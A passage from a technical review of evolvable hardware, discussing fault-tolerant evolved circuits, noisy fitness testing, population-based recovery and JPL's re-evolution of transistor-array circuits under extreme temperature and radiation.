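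As with the AND gate, the scores need careful interpretation because a dead circuit, with every output at 0, gets 50 of the 64 bits right.

NTNU's *Evolvable Hardware* lists the follow-up papers that Hartmann wrote in Trondheim with Pauline Haddow, Frode Eskelund and others. The group evolved adders as well as multipliers in simulations where gates could both add noise and fail. Performance declined gradually as noise and failures increased.

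Miller and Hartmann did not compare their circuits with conventional designs, so it is hard to judge how good they are. Conventional designs usually use three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote on each output. The smallest known digital multiplier made from their two types of multiplexer has 7 gates, so three copies need 21. A voter can be made from two more multiplexers, so the four outputs need 8, for a total of 29 gates, one fewer than in the large evolved circuits. Without noise, a single stuck gate would affect the result only if it were one of the four that produce the final outputs. A randomly placed stuck-at-1 fault would make an average of 1.7 bits out of 64 wrong. An evolved circuit would have to do better than this to be worthwhile, at least where noise is not a problem.

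Canham and Tyrrell (2002) included faults in the fitness test of a simple oscillator on an actual FPGA, and reported a twelvefold increase in fault tolerance over a control oscillator (*Evolved fault tolerance in evolvable hardware*). In 2007, Haddow, Hartmann and Djupdal were still looking for a fair way to compare evolved and traditional fault-tolerant circuits, and described the problems in their own work as "toy problems" (*Addressing the Metric Challenge*).

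### Filters with damaged components

A component can also be partly broken. In *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper-evident analog circuits*, Kim, Wong and Lipson (2009) modelled this by adding one resistor. A resistor in parallel with the component acts as a partial short circuit, which gets worse as the resistance falls. A resistor in series acts as a partial disconnection, which gets worse as the resistance rises.

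Most of the evolved circuits were low-pass filters, meant to pass signals below 1 kHz and block those above 2 kHz. A simulator calculated each filter's output at 101 frequencies between 1 Hz and 100 kHz. The filter's score was 1 divided by the sum of its errors, with errors above 0.01 volts counting ten times as much.

To measure robustness, Kim, Wong and Lipson attached the resistor to each component in turn and recorded the lowest score. They repeated this for 101 levels of damage to get a curve of worst-case performance, and defined robustness as the area under the curve. A circuit degrades gracefully if this curve falls gradually as the damage increases. The height of the curve matters too, since a filter that barely works can also have a smooth curve.

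Calculating the whole curve for every candidate would have taken too long, so most runs tested only one or two levels of damage. The table shows averages over five runs. The damage level is 1 divided by the resistance in kilohms for short circuits, and the resistance itself for disconnections.

| Damage | Levels tested during evolution | Area under curve | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
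| Short circuit | None | 1.63 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Short circuit | 0 and 2 | 3.11 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Short circuit | 0 and a random level | 2.14 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Disconnection | None | 1.14 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Disconnection | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.23 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Disconnection | 0 and 2 | 1.20 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Disconnection | 0 and a random level | 1.07 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

The method worked well for short circuits. The area nearly doubled, but the peak score was lower. At the most severe short circuit, the best robust filter's response had degraded by only 6.27 percent of the maximum possible, while a filter evolved in the ordinary way no longer worked as a filter.

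The results for disconnections are less convincing. Kim, Wong and Lipson chose the filters tested at 0.5 and 1.5 as the most robust, and the best of these degraded by only 3.52 percent. But the average gain in area was small compared with the variation between runs, and these filters, whose fitness test did not include an undamaged circuit, never scored above about 0.02 at any level of damage. Testing at 0 and 2 gave almost the same area and a much better peak score, so I would not call the flatter curve an improvement.

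Both kinds of robust filter had about as many components as the ordinary ones, 9 or 10, and had larger areas under their curves than standard Butterworth and Chebyshev filters. Evolution needed two to three times as many simulations as usual. It would have needed about five times more again if the algorithm had not abandoned each candidate as soon as its score fell below the worst parent's. In another run, a second evolutionary algorithm chose new damage levels every 500 generations to find those that best predicted the full ranking. That run took 1,000 generations to reach the robustness that fixed levels had reached in 10,000.

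Kim, Wong and Lipson also built the filters from standard parts, rounding each component value to the nearest one available. The robust filters behaved much as they had in simulation.

### How much noise and how many tests

With too many faults, every candidate can fail, leaving no fitness differences for selection to act on. Milano and Nolfi (2016), in *Robustness to Faults Promotes Evolvability*, avoided this by adjusting the fault rate after each generation. They evolved digital circuits that indicate whether the number of ones among four inputs is even. Each gate gave the wrong output with a probability between 0.04 and 0.8. They raised this probability when circuits performed well despite faults and lowered it when they did not. Constant fault rates gave worse results.

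Each candidate had one trial without faults and 200 with them. Its fitness was the average of its fault-free score and its mean score in the worst trials. Averaging the worst trials is a compromise between using the mean of all trials and using the minimum, and averaging the worst quarter was among the best settings. The resulting circuits were larger than those evolved without faults, whereas messy gates had the opposite effect. A spare gate can compensate for a broken one, but in a messy circuit it also adds noise.

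After 6,000 generations, 60 percent of the runs with faults had found a circuit that was perfect when undamaged, compared with 50 percent of the runs without. But the runs with faults tested each circuit 201 times per generation, which comes to about 1.2 million trials for each place in the population. The runs without faults used one trial per circuit per generation and all succeeded within 300,000 generations, a quarter as many trials. Adding faults is therefore worthwhile for robustness, but it doesn't reduce the number of trials needed.

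When each candidate gets few tests, a worse circuit can beat a better one by luck. At a disturbance of up to 5 percent, circuit N from the earlier example averages 0.20, but it still beats B in about 5 percent of single tests. If a population contains one B and 50 circuits like N, and each is tested once, the chance that at least one N beats B is about 92 percent.

Repeated tests reduce this risk. Averaging n tests divides the standard error by √n (Halim, Singh and Ray, 2026, *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation*). N's single scores have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the average of 15 tests has a standard error of 0.08, and N has practically no chance of beating B.

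An algorithm can also use its tests on a larger population. With 1,024 tests per generation, it could test 1,024 candidates once each or 4 candidates 256 times each. In theory, the larger population works better for some simple problems, but Halim and colleagues cite experiments in which this advantage depended on conditions such as equal noise for all candidates. Fragile circuits don't meet this condition, since N's scores vary more than 20 times as much as B's. Halim and colleagues instead give more tests to promising candidates and stop testing when the ranking is certain enough.

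Retesting a surviving parent seems an obvious precaution, but it can backfire. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, studied an algorithm that keeps one string of n bits and replaces it whenever a mutated copy scores at least as well. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, and with probability q, noise flips one random bit before scoring. If the algorithm retests the parent every time, it becomes extremely slow on long strings unless q is tiny. If it keeps the old score, the expected number of steps is at most about

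which is 6n² even when noise affects half the tests. Each retest is another chance for a good parent to look bad and be replaced by something worse. A parent with a lucky score does less harm, because a single mutation can produce a string that really deserves that score.

That last condition may not hold for circuits. If N gets a lucky 1.00 and keeps that score, B can never replace N, because B's best possible score is 0.90. When the aim is robustness, retesting the parent and averaging the results is safer.

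### Disturbances that noise leaves out

Noise selects for tolerance only of the quantities it disturbs. If the disturbances are small, independent and zero on average, the average fitness is approximately

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise on quantity i, and fᵢ″ is the curvature of the fitness in that direction. At a peak the curvature is negative, and the narrower the peak, the larger the penalty. If sᵢ is zero, the penalty disappears, however narrow the peak is. A circuit evolved with noisy voltages can therefore still depend on an exact delay. Kim, Wong and Lipson never damaged the source and load resistors, so their filters may be fragile there.

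Differences between chips are also hard to imitate with noise because they stay the same from one test to the next. In a separate experiment, Miller and Hartmann drew each gate's random value once and kept it for the whole run, which gave every gate a permanent offset like a manufacturing difference. Some of the evolved multipliers used these offsets to work with only six gates, one fewer than the apparent digital minimum. One of them, evolved with m = 0.4, had gates with offsets of 0.3978 and −0.3906, and there is no reason to expect it to work with a different set.

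Adding a little fresh noise would not necessarily prevent this. A disturbance of up to 0.05 would leave the first offset between about 0.35 and 0.45, so a circuit could still rely on it. Evolution on a real chip with added noise has the same weakness, because the chip's peculiarities are present in every test.

Independent noise also tends to cancel out. If the delays of 100 gates in series vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 5 percent, the total delay has a standard deviation of only 0.5 percent. If every gate on a chip is 5 percent slower, the total delay is 5 percent longer, which is ten times that standard deviation. A shift of this size is realistic, since the ring oscillators on Whitley and colleagues' four boards differed by almost 6 percent.

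Simulated corners and random draws stay fixed throughout a test, so they represent such differences better. On real hardware, an experimenter can slow all the gates together by lowering the supply voltage, but needs another chip to reproduce the differences between individual transistors.

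## Fault tolerance that arises from mutation and from the population

Mutation disturbs the candidate circuits even if nobody adds noise or faults to the fitness test, because most of each new generation consists of mutated copies. Thompson argued that this alone makes evolved circuits somewhat tolerant of faults. A design lasts only if enough of its offspring work, and most of them differ from it by a mutation or two, so evolution favours designs whose close variants also work. If a hardware fault has the same effect as one of these mutations, the damaged circuit is therefore likely to keep working.

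### Selection for designs that survive mutation

Thompson first tried the idea on an artificial problem with strings of five bits:

| String | Fitness |
|---|---|
| 00000 | 10 |
| 11111 | 9 |
| Four ones and a zero | 5 |
| Any other | 0 |

The best string is 00000, but every string within three mutations of it scores zero. Thompson started with 30 copies of 00000 and an average of one mutation per string. In 100 runs of 200 generations each, the population nearly always moved away from 00000 and settled around 11111.

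At this mutation rate, a copy has a 33 percent chance of being exact and a 41 percent chance of having one mutation. The average offspring of 00000 therefore scores about 3.3, and the average offspring of 11111 about 5.0. If the best string has two offspring on average, as in the tone discriminator run, each 00000 leaves only about 0.66 exact copies, too few to keep the population at 00000. The string 11111 leaves no more exact copies, but its one-bit mutants also rank highly, and some of their offspring mutate back.

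In these runs the algorithm did not protect its best string from mutation. When it always kept an unmutated copy of it, as many hardware experiments do, the population still moved if the fitness scores had more than 10 percent noise or if the two peaks were equally high.

To test whether the effect occurs on less contrived problems, Thompson used random fitness landscapes over 20-bit strings, in which each bit's contribution depended on ten others. He evolved a population of 1,000 for 100 generations and calculated the average loss of fitness from a single mutation to the best string. For comparison, he searched all 1,048,576 strings of a new random landscape for the one closest in fitness to the evolved string. Over 250 repetitions, mutations reduced the fitness of the evolved strings by 5 percent less than that of the comparison strings. With some other settings, the difference later reached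 10 percent.

That is a small effect, and Thompson did not know whether it had practical importance. The low mutation rate may partly explain why it was small. Only about one string in ten mutated in each generation, so even if all of a string's mutants were worthless, about 90 percent of its offspring would still be intact. At an average of one mutation per string, only 36 percent would be intact, and selection for tolerant designs should be much stronger.

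### A robot controller held in memory

Thompson's practical example was a two-wheeled robot that had to keep moving and stay away from the walls of its enclosure. Its controller was a memory chip that stored what to do next for each combination of sonar signals and present state. Evolution set 32 bits of this memory, the clock period, and which of six signals were synchronized to the clock. During the fitness tests, the real wheels spun in the air while a simulator supplied the sonar echoes. After about 40 generations, the robot could reliably reach the middle of a real enclosure, even when it started in a corner.

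Each of the 32 memory bits was also a bit of the genotype. A stuck memory bit always reads 0 or always reads 1. If that is already the bit's correct value, the fault has no effect. Otherwise, it has exactly the same effect as a mutation of that bit. Thompson emulated all 32 harmful faults by flipping one bit at a time, and averaged the robot's performance over sixteen 90-second runs for each fault.

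The controller was quite robust to these faults, but it is unclear how much of this was due to mutation. This type of controller may tolerate faults no matter how it is designed. Thompson could not check this because he had no other way to make equally good controllers for comparison.

Thompson then included faults in the fitness test. Testing 30 controllers with all 32 faults would take 24 hours per generation, at 90 seconds per fault. Choosing faults at random is quicker, but controllers that happen to avoid their critical faults then score best. Thompson therefore wanted to use only the most damaging fault, but this differed between the designs in the population. According to Gordon and Bentley, he averaged the memory bits of the whole population into a "consensus individual", so that one controller could represent all of them. Finding its worst fault would take 48 minutes at 90 seconds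 per fault.

Controllers that tolerated any single fault eventually evolved, after the temporary loss of tolerance described earlier. Evolution without faults in the fitness test had not produced such controllers.

Thompson also suggested letting a second population of faults evolve to find the controllers' weaknesses. Daniel Hillis had similarly evolved test cases for sorting networks, which worked better than merely varying them. The two populations can get stuck in a cycle, though, with each new fault undoing the tolerance gained against an earlier one. Layzell (1998) noted in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* that the approach had not yet produced useful results in evolvable hardware.

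### Evolved and hand-designed sorting networks

Sorting networks allow the comparison that was missing for the robot, because the smallest known designs can serve as a benchmark. In *Representation and robustness for evolved sorting networks*, Masner, Cavalieri and colleagues (1999) evolved networks both in simulation and for the FPGA family that Thompson used. In *Size versus robustness in evolved sorting networks*, Masner and colleagues (2000) compared evolved networks with minimal ones under faults such as outputs stuck at 1. They introduced bitwise stability, a measure meant to compare robustness independently of size.

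Gordon and Bentley report that robustness first rose and then fell as the evolved networks grew. If robustness came only from unused gates, it should have kept rising, because a random fault in a larger network would be more likely to hit one. Networks with a linear-list genotype lost robustness faster as they grew than networks with a tree genotype.

A later study from the same university weakens the case that evolution itself causes fault tolerance. In *Inherent Fault Tolerance in Evolved Sorting Networks*, Shepherd and Foster examined a larger and more diverse set of networks than earlier work had, and found the link between evolution and robustness "unclear". Their result deserves more weight than the robot experiment, which tested a single controller without a comparison.

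Selection for tolerance to mutation can also slow evolution down. Milano, Pagliuca and Nolfi (2017) compared two algorithms for evolving digital circuits. One keeps a single parent and tests several mutants of it, while the other keeps many parents and adds one mutant at a time. The single-parent algorithm did much better. With many parents, selection among circuits of equal fitness favored those whose offspring were more likely to survive mutation, and these were simple circuits that were hard to improve.

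A simple circuit probably survives mutation because it uses few genes. If it uses 10 of 100 gates, 90 percent of random gate faults will hit gates it doesn't use. But a compact human design placed in the same array would have the same advantage, so this kind of tolerance is no reason to prefer evolution.

### Spare designs in the population

In another experiment with the robot, Thompson left one memory bit permanently stuck and continued evolving the controllers. At first, no controller in the population did as well as the best one had before the fault. After ten generations, the best and average fitness had recovered.

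When a fault breaks the best circuit, another member of the same population sometimes still works. Layzell called this populational fault tolerance. His experiments, as Gordon and Bentley describe them, support neither of two plausible explanations: that the population contains several different designs, or that the best circuit has redundant parts that a mutation can bring into use.

To rule out the first possibility, Layzell evolved circuits with a hillclimber, which keeps only one circuit and improves it by mutation. He then made 50 copies of the final circuit, each with one bit changed. These copies tolerated faults about as well as an evolved population, although they all came from one circuit.

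The replacements were descendants of earlier best designs that worked in a different way. Evolution changes a circuit bit by bit, and there is no selection pressure to remove parts the circuit no longer uses. Suppose a circuit takes its output from gate 5, and a mutation then moves the output to gate 9, which gives a slightly better signal. The genes for the old arrangement remain, and a single mutation can move the output back. If gate 9 breaks, a circuit whose output has moved back to gate 5 still works, though perhaps a little worse than the best one did.

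If this explanation is right, the population will not help when a fault hits a part that both the old and the new design need. Layzell later used the evolutionary history of more than 80 circuits to predict which faults would leave a working alternative, and was right in over 80 percent of cases. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often an alternative existed. If one existed for three quarters of the faults, always predicting an alternative would be right 75 percent of the time.

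Separately evolved designs can also provide replacements. Tyrrell and colleagues evolved oscillators with 16 hillclimbers that never exchanged genes, so the circuits had no shared history. When a fault broke the best oscillator, another often kept a fairly high fitness. Evolving separate designs takes more computation than making 50 mutants of one circuit, but it should help with some faults in parts that all designs in one lineage share.

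### Preparing for known faults or keeping a population

*Fault-Tolerant Evolvable Hardware Using Field-Programmable Transistor Arrays* (Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues, 2000) compared this use of the population with including faults in the fitness test. The team, at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, connected two of the laboratory's FPTA cells through six switches and created faults by holding one switch open or closed.

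In the fitness-based method, each candidate's score included its performance with faults present. In the population-based method, evolution took place without faults. When a fault then broke the best circuit, the system searched the final population for a working one. If there was none, evolution resumed with the fault in place.

The two tasks were an analogue multiplier, evolved in SPICE, and an XNOR gate, evolved on the chip. An XNOR gate's output is high when its two inputs are equal.

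| Population-based method | Multiplier | XNOR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Switches in the genotype | 54 | 62 |
| Population | 128 | 200 |
| Generations before any fault | 60 | 60 |
| Faults that impaired the best circuit | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Of these, faults with an acceptable replacement in the population | 2 | 2 |
| Further generations for the others | 60, 60 and 100 | 30 for one of the two |
| Average fitness compared with the fitness-based method | 1.4% higher | 9.5% higher |
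| Circuits tested compared with the fitness-based method | 20% fewer | 57% fewer |

The population therefore held an acceptable replacement for only four of the nine faults that needed one. The other five required more evolution, which was not always faster than evolving a circuit from scratch. Keymeulen and colleagues conclude that a repair takes 20 to 50 percent less time than starting over. That fits the XNOR repair that took 30 generations, but the three multiplier repairs took at least as many generations as evolving the original circuit did.

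Recovery times are reported in generations and numbers of tests, not in seconds. For the XNOR gate, the slower input was a 50 Hz square wave, so a test over one full cycle lasts 20 milliseconds. Testing a population of 200 circuits would take at least 4 seconds, and 30 generations would take at least 2 minutes, not counting the time to load each circuit. A 4-second pause is acceptable for many devices but too long for an aircraft's control system.

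The main advantage of the fitness-based method is that its circuit keeps working after a fault without a search. The fitness figures in the table do not measure this. They also favour the population-based method because it can use a different circuit for each fault, chosen or evolved after the fault appears, whereas the fitness-based method was meant to produce one circuit that copes with every fault.

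The fitness test for the XNOR gate included three of the six faults. The best circuit worked with all three because the affected switches were already set to the positions in which the faults would hold them, so the faults changed nothing. When Keymeulen and colleagues held switches in the opposite positions, the circuit performed worse. It still produced XNOR with the three faults that the test had left out, though less accurately. A fairer test would hold each switch open in one trial and closed in another, so that no setting could avoid both faults.

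A second run of each experiment gave similar results, but two tasks and six faults each are too few to settle which method is better. If engineers know which faults to expect and the device can't stop, the fitness-based method is the obvious choice. The population-based method doesn't need a list of faults in advance, which matters more on a long space mission.

However, the hardware that runs the search can break too, and Keymeulen and colleagues leave open how to protect it. *Attaining Fault Tolerance through Self-adaption* (2008) found few, if any, such systems in operation more than 15 years after the field began.

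### Where the protection ends

The switch faults in these experiments closely resembled mutations, because each faulty switch corresponded to a bit of the genotype. Many real faults resemble mutations less. In an FPGA cell with a four-input lookup table, a mutation may change one of the table's 16 bits. If the cell's output sticks at 1, the effect is the same as changing every 0 in the table to 1, which in a typical table takes about eight mutations. A circuit that tolerates any single mutation may not tolerate eight in the same cell. A partly broken component, like those in Kim, Wong and Lipson's filters, may not correspond to any mutation.

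The choice of genotype therefore affects which faults the evolved circuits tolerate. Mutation prepares the population for dead gates if one bit switches a whole gate off, but probably less well if the bits only adjust what the gate calculates. A designer who expects a particular kind of fault could add a mutation that imitates it, without running extra tests on faulty circuits.

If all members of a population rely on the same part, a fault in that part breaks them all, however large the population is. Layzell's results show that a population can look converged and still hold the remains of an older design, but it is a matter of chance whether those remains use the broken part.

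Evolution can also reward circuits for failing under different faults. *Using Negative Correlation to Evolve Fault-Tolerant Circuits* describes this for ensembles of small multipliers. The fitness function measures how much the circuits' fault patterns overlap, and the evolved ensembles tolerated simulated faults better as a result. Suppose three circuits each give a wrong answer 10 percent of the time and the majority decides. The majority is also wrong 10 percent of the time if the circuits always fail together, but only 2.8 percent of the time if they fail independently.

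This kind of fault tolerance does little to help a circuit work on another chip or at another temperature. A mutation changes only one part of a circuit, while heat changes the delay of every cell at once. Thompson's tone discriminator evolved under mutation for 5,000 generations, but its output still began to fail about 12 degrees above its usual temperature.

The population may help a little more than mutation does. When Thompson moved the tone discriminator's population to another part of the chip, a different member worked almost perfectly there, but this test used the same chip in the same room. An experimenter would have to load every member onto a new chip, not only the best one, to learn whether a population also contains replacements that work there. Testing 50 circuits for 5 seconds each would take just over 4 minutes.

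## Re-evolving a circuit in place after heat, cold or radiation

A population of circuits that evolved at room temperature may contain none that work on a much hotter chip. Evolution can then resume on the hot chip itself. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked on this idea for about ten years, mainly for spacecraft. Spacecraft electronics may face temperatures from −235 °C on Triton, a moon of Neptune, to more than 460 °C on Venus, and nobody can replace a part that fails there.

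### The recovery loop

NASA Tech Briefs describes a simple loop:

1. Measure the error in the circuit's output.
2. If the error exceeds a threshold, resume evolution on the same chip under the present conditions, perhaps starting from earlier configurations.
3. Stop when a candidate's error falls below the threshold, and use that candidate.

A circuit re-evolved in place has to score well only under the chip's current conditions, unlike a single circuit meant to work under all conditions. The chip is already in those current conditions, so the search needs no oven and no model of how transistors behave at 200 °C. The search also adapts the circuit to that chip's manufacturing differences.

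The circuit can't do its normal job during the search, and most candidates give wrong outputs. If the circuit controls a valve, the system has to disconnect the valve first. But this changes the load, and a candidate that works without the load may fail with it. In experiments with the laboratory's chips in 2004, Sekanina evolved logic gates that worked separately but never when connected to one another. Including a load in the fitness test did not help. The search should therefore test each candidate with a dummy load as close as possible to the real one, and the system should check the winner again after reconnecting the real load.

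### Recovery on a hot chip

The laboratory tried the loop in simulation with an AND gate evolved for 27 °C. The gate's output got worse as the simulated temperature rose to 180 °C, and evolution at that temperature then produced a close approximation of a working gate. Stoica, Keymeulen and Zebulum (2001), in *Evolvable hardware solutions for extreme temperature electronics*, reported recovery on a real chip at 250 °C. They also simulated a conventional AND gate, which failed at 320 °C, and evolved one that worked accurately at that temperature.

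*High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues, 2004) used a larger transistor array, the FPTA-2. It has 64 cells, each with 14 transistors and 44 switches, and about 5,000 bits configure the chip. A separate signal processor ran the algorithm, generated the test signals and measured the responses. A jet of hot air, aimed through a hole in a ceramic shield, heated the silicon more than the package, whose connections might not have survived above 280 °C.

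The team evolved each circuit at room temperature, heated the chip until the circuit failed, and then evolved it again at that temperature:

| Circuit | Task | Cells evolved | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-wave rectifier | Follow a 2 kHz sine wave for half of each cycle and stay at 1 volt for the other half | 2 | 280 °C |
| Amplifier | Double the size of a 1 kHz sine wave | 3, connected to a human-designed amplifier in a fourth cell | 245 °C |
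| Low-pass filter | Pass a 1 kHz tone and block a 10 kHz tone | 10 | 230 °C |

For the rectifier, the algorithm used a population of 100 candidates. In each generation it kept the best 9 percent unchanged and applied crossover at a rate of 70 percent and mutation at a rate of 4 percent to the rest. The other two circuits used similar settings. Many of the tests took less than 2 milliseconds, and a run of 100 to 200 generations took about 20 seconds. That is fast enough for the surface of the Moon, where a day lasts about a month and the temperature usually changes over hours.

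The rectifier recovered well. Its fitness function summed the errors over all samples, so lower scores were better. The first random population averaged about 100,000. Evolution reduced this to about 4,500 at room temperature and about 6,000 on the hot chip.

This difference affects the choice of threshold for the loop. With a threshold of 5,000, the search at 280 °C might never end, although it has already found a usable rectifier. A threshold of 8,000 would avoid this. Stopping the search at a somewhat lower error than the one that starts it would also help, because otherwise a little measurement noise could restart it immediately.

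The filter recovered only partly:

| | Gain at 1 kHz | Fall in gain from 1 to 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Original circuit at 27 °C | 3 dB | 14.6 dB |
| Original circuit at 230 °C | −12 dB | 4.2 dB |
| Re-evolved circuit at 230 °C | 1 dB | 6.8 dB |

The original filter passed the 1 kHz tone about 5.4 times as strongly as the 10 kHz tone. Heat reduced this ratio to 1.6, and re-evolving the circuit raised it only to 2.2. The 1 kHz tone was almost back to its original strength, but the filter let through too much of the 10 kHz tone for many applications. A longer search or more cells might have improved the result.

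Above 280 °C, leakage currents made the chip's switches behave like fixed resistors, whatever their control voltage. Evolution then can't change the circuit, even if the transistors still work. The AND gate evolved in simulation for 320 °C would therefore have to be built as a fixed circuit without programmable switches.

The recovery temperatures are also far below those on Venus. Keymeulen and colleagues suggested combining reconfiguration with materials that tolerate more heat, such as silicon carbide. They also cautioned that failure rates and lifetimes are the real limits in applications, so a circuit that recovers in 20 seconds at 280 °C may not last long at that temperature.

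### Recovery in liquid nitrogen

Cold is often easier on transistors than heat because it reduces leakage and makes charge carriers more mobile. The main limit comes at about −233 °C, where too few of the impurities added to silicon to supply those carriers release their charge. A silicon circuit should therefore work on the Moon, but on Triton it would be at that limit.

Sekanina tested an FPTA-2 in liquid nitrogen at −196.5 °C. One task was to evolve an oscillator that a digital input could turn on and off. A circuit evolved at room temperature produced a 70 kHz sine wave, which became distorted in the cold. A new evolutionary run at −196.5 °C, which started from random circuits rather than the old one, largely removed the distortion.

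Another run evolved a NOR gate in the cold, using two cells, 100 candidates and 300 generations. The gate behaved almost identically at room temperature on a different FPTA-2, even though its fitness test had included only one chip at one temperature. However, this was a single gate, and its output only had to be high or low, so it could tolerate more error than a filter or an oscillator can.

Sekanina acknowledges that these tests were short, used simple circuits and did not repeatedly cool and warm the chip.

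Some circuits are hard to evolve even at room temperature. In the same thesis, only about one run in 30 produced a working one-bit memory from the chip's transistors. Each run tested 100 candidates per generation for 300 to 1,000 generations. At 2 milliseconds per test, one run would take 1 to 3 minutes, and a success would take 30 to 100 minutes on average. In more than 100 attempts at a slightly more complicated memory circuit, the best result still failed one of the later tests. In a system that relies on in-place recovery, such circuits are probably better built with conventional hardware.

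### One configuration per temperature band

The NOR gate may be unusual in working well at room temperature, since the populations that Stoica and colleagues re-evolved at extreme temperatures often did worse under normal conditions. A circuit that a spacecraft repaired during a hot day could therefore fail again in the evening.

Testing fitness at the normal temperature too would prevent this, but the chip can't be at two temperatures at once. The system could simulate the normal condition or use a second chip in a heated or cooled box, although avoiding such boxes is one reason to use the method.

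A simpler precaution is to save the old configuration before the search begins. Over time, the system builds up a set of circuits, each for one part of the temperature range. Keymeulen and colleagues also consider evolving these circuits before launch and storing them. It would be safest to evolve them on the same chip that will fly, because manufacturing differs from chip to chip.

Storing a separate configuration for each temperature band takes little memory. Temperatures on the Moon range from −180 to 125 °C, a span of 305 degrees. A circuit as sensitive as Thompson's tone discriminator, which was reliable over about 10 degrees, would need about 31 configurations to cover that span. At 5,000 bits each, they would take up about 19 kilobytes. Less sensitive circuits would need fewer configurations.

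The temperature bands should overlap. If one configuration works only from 0 to 50 °C and the next only from 50 to 100 °C, a chip that hovers around 50 °C would keep switching between them, and a thermometer error of 3 °C could lead it to use the wrong one. Each configuration therefore needs tests across its whole band and a little beyond both ends.

Alternatively, the system can measure the error of each stored configuration and choose the one with the lowest. At 2 milliseconds per test, trying all 31 takes about 0.06 seconds. This needs no thermometer, and it also works when a circuit has aged and a configuration from a neighbouring band now performs better. The system needs to resume evolution only if every stored configuration fails, and the best few are then a sensible starting population.

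### Radiation damage

Radiation leaves trapped charge in a transistor's insulating layers, which shifts the transistor's turn-on voltage and can increase leakage. The damage builds up with the total dose, measured in rads. Some fades with time, but much can remain after a spacecraft leaves the high-radiation area.

Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary recovery of electronic circuits from radiation induced faults*, exposed FPTA-2 chips to doses of up to 350 kilorads (krad). Several circuits, including a rectifier and a digital-to-analogue converter, degraded or stopped working before 100 krad. Evolution restored the correct functions by changing about 1,500 switches. It could bypass damaged transistors or use them in a new arrangement that suited their altered behaviour.

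*Characterization and Recovery of Deep Sub Micron (DSM) Technologies Behavior Under Radiation* (Stoica, Wang and colleagues, 2005) also reports how individual n-type transistors changed at doses up to 300 krad. Circuits on the chip degraded or failed before 200 krad, but several functions survived beyond 250 krad with re-evolution. The laboratory had first demonstrated recovery with an electron beam. *Circuit recovery under gamma ray radiation* (Stoica, Wang and colleagues, 2005) reports the same dose figures with gamma rays from cobalt-60, so the method doesn't seem to depend on one kind of radiation source.

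For those functions, re-evolution extended the tolerable dose by at least a quarter, which could add years to a mission where the dose accumulates slowly. But Sekanina cites a requirement of 5,000 krad for some future NASA missions, and 350 krad is 7 percent of that. On those missions, the chip would still need shielding or a manufacturing process designed to resist radiation.

Stored configurations help less with radiation than with temperature. A chip that has absorbed 200 krad will not return to its state at 50 krad, so a circuit evolved at the lower dose may never be the best choice again. Engineers could irradiate another chip before launch and evolve circuits for each dose, but its damage would differ in detail from that of the chip in flight. The evolutionary loop would probably have to run repeatedly as the dose increases.

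A single particle can also flip a bit in the configuration memory without damaging any transistor. Reloading the saved configuration corrects the bit immediately, so the system should try that before it starts a search.

### Keeping the search itself running

In the heat experiments, only the transistor array was heated. The signal processor stayed at room temperature, and Keymeulen and colleagues assumed it had no faults. The liquid nitrogen tests also exposed only the array, because the processor board stopped working below −110 °C. Kumar (2005) writes in *Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers* that the processor that runs evolution "cannot degrade substantially".

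The converters matter as much as the processor. A digital-to-analogue converter produces the test signal, and an analogue-to-digital converter measures the response. If the analogue-to-digital converter reads 5 percent low, evolving an amplifier with a target gain of 2 will favour a true gain of about 2.1. The measured error will be close to zero, so the loop will stop and report success.

Sharing one reference voltage between the converters helps with some errors. If the reference rises by 5 percent, the test signal becomes 5 percent larger, but the other converter's readings shrink in proportion, so the amplifier still gets the right gain. The rectifier, however, has to hold its output at 1 volt for half of each cycle, and evolution would set that output to 1.05 volts. A clock that runs fast would raise the frequencies of the test tones, and evolution would tune the filter to the wrong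 frequencies.

The search therefore needs at least one stable voltage and one stable clock that are not evolved. *Temperature Sensitivity and Compensation on a Reconfigurable Platform* (Shah, Toreyin and colleagues, 2018) provides designed current and voltage references as standard blocks for a later reconfigurable analogue chip, to reduce variation caused by temperature.

In 2005, the laboratory began testing whether the supporting parts could work in the same conditions as the circuit. *Re-Configurable Electronics Characterization under Extreme Thermal Environment* (Stoica, Lacayo and colleagues, 2005) reports that a commercial FPGA, the Xilinx Virtex-II Pro, worked correctly at the temperatures tested between −180 and 120 °C. A related conference paper, *Re-configurable Electronics Behavior Under Extreme Thermal Environment*, extends the lower end to −193 °C and reports that the transistor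 array worked across the same range. Kumar describes extensive tests of the data converters between −180 and 120 °C.

A year later, Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues combined these parts in *Self-Adaptive System Based on Field Programmable Gate Array for Extreme Temperature Electronics* (2006). A commercial FPGA and commercial data converters monitored a reconfigurable analogue chip and restored its lost functions without outside help. Both the control system and the chip operated from −180 to 120 °C.

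This answers the main objection to the earlier experiments, at least for conditions like those on the Moon. The upper limit is still more than 100 degrees below the temperatures at which the rectifier, amplifier and filter recovered. At those temperatures, the processor and converters would have to be kept somewhere cooler, and the wires connecting them to the hot chip would become part of the circuit.

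### The Self-Reconfigurable Analog Array

The 2005 tests also pointed to an easier kind of recovery. They included a filter made from capacitors and amplifiers that turn an input voltage into an output current. In the simplest filter of this kind, the cutoff frequency is

where C is the capacitance and g is the output current per volt of input. Temperature changes g, and a bias voltage can change it back. Stoica, Lacayo and colleagues restored the amplifier block in the cold by raising its bias to 0.85 volts, and in the heat by lowering it from 0.8 to about 0.75 volts. They then used the same adjustment to recover a complete low-pass filter.

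A circuit with one bias voltage doesn't need evolution, because testing 50 values at 2 milliseconds each takes a tenth of a second. Ten interacting biases with 50 values each have about 10¹⁷ combinations, which is too many to test one by one, so a search algorithm becomes useful again. The search is still much easier than arranging individual transistors into a circuit, because every candidate is a version of a known filter.

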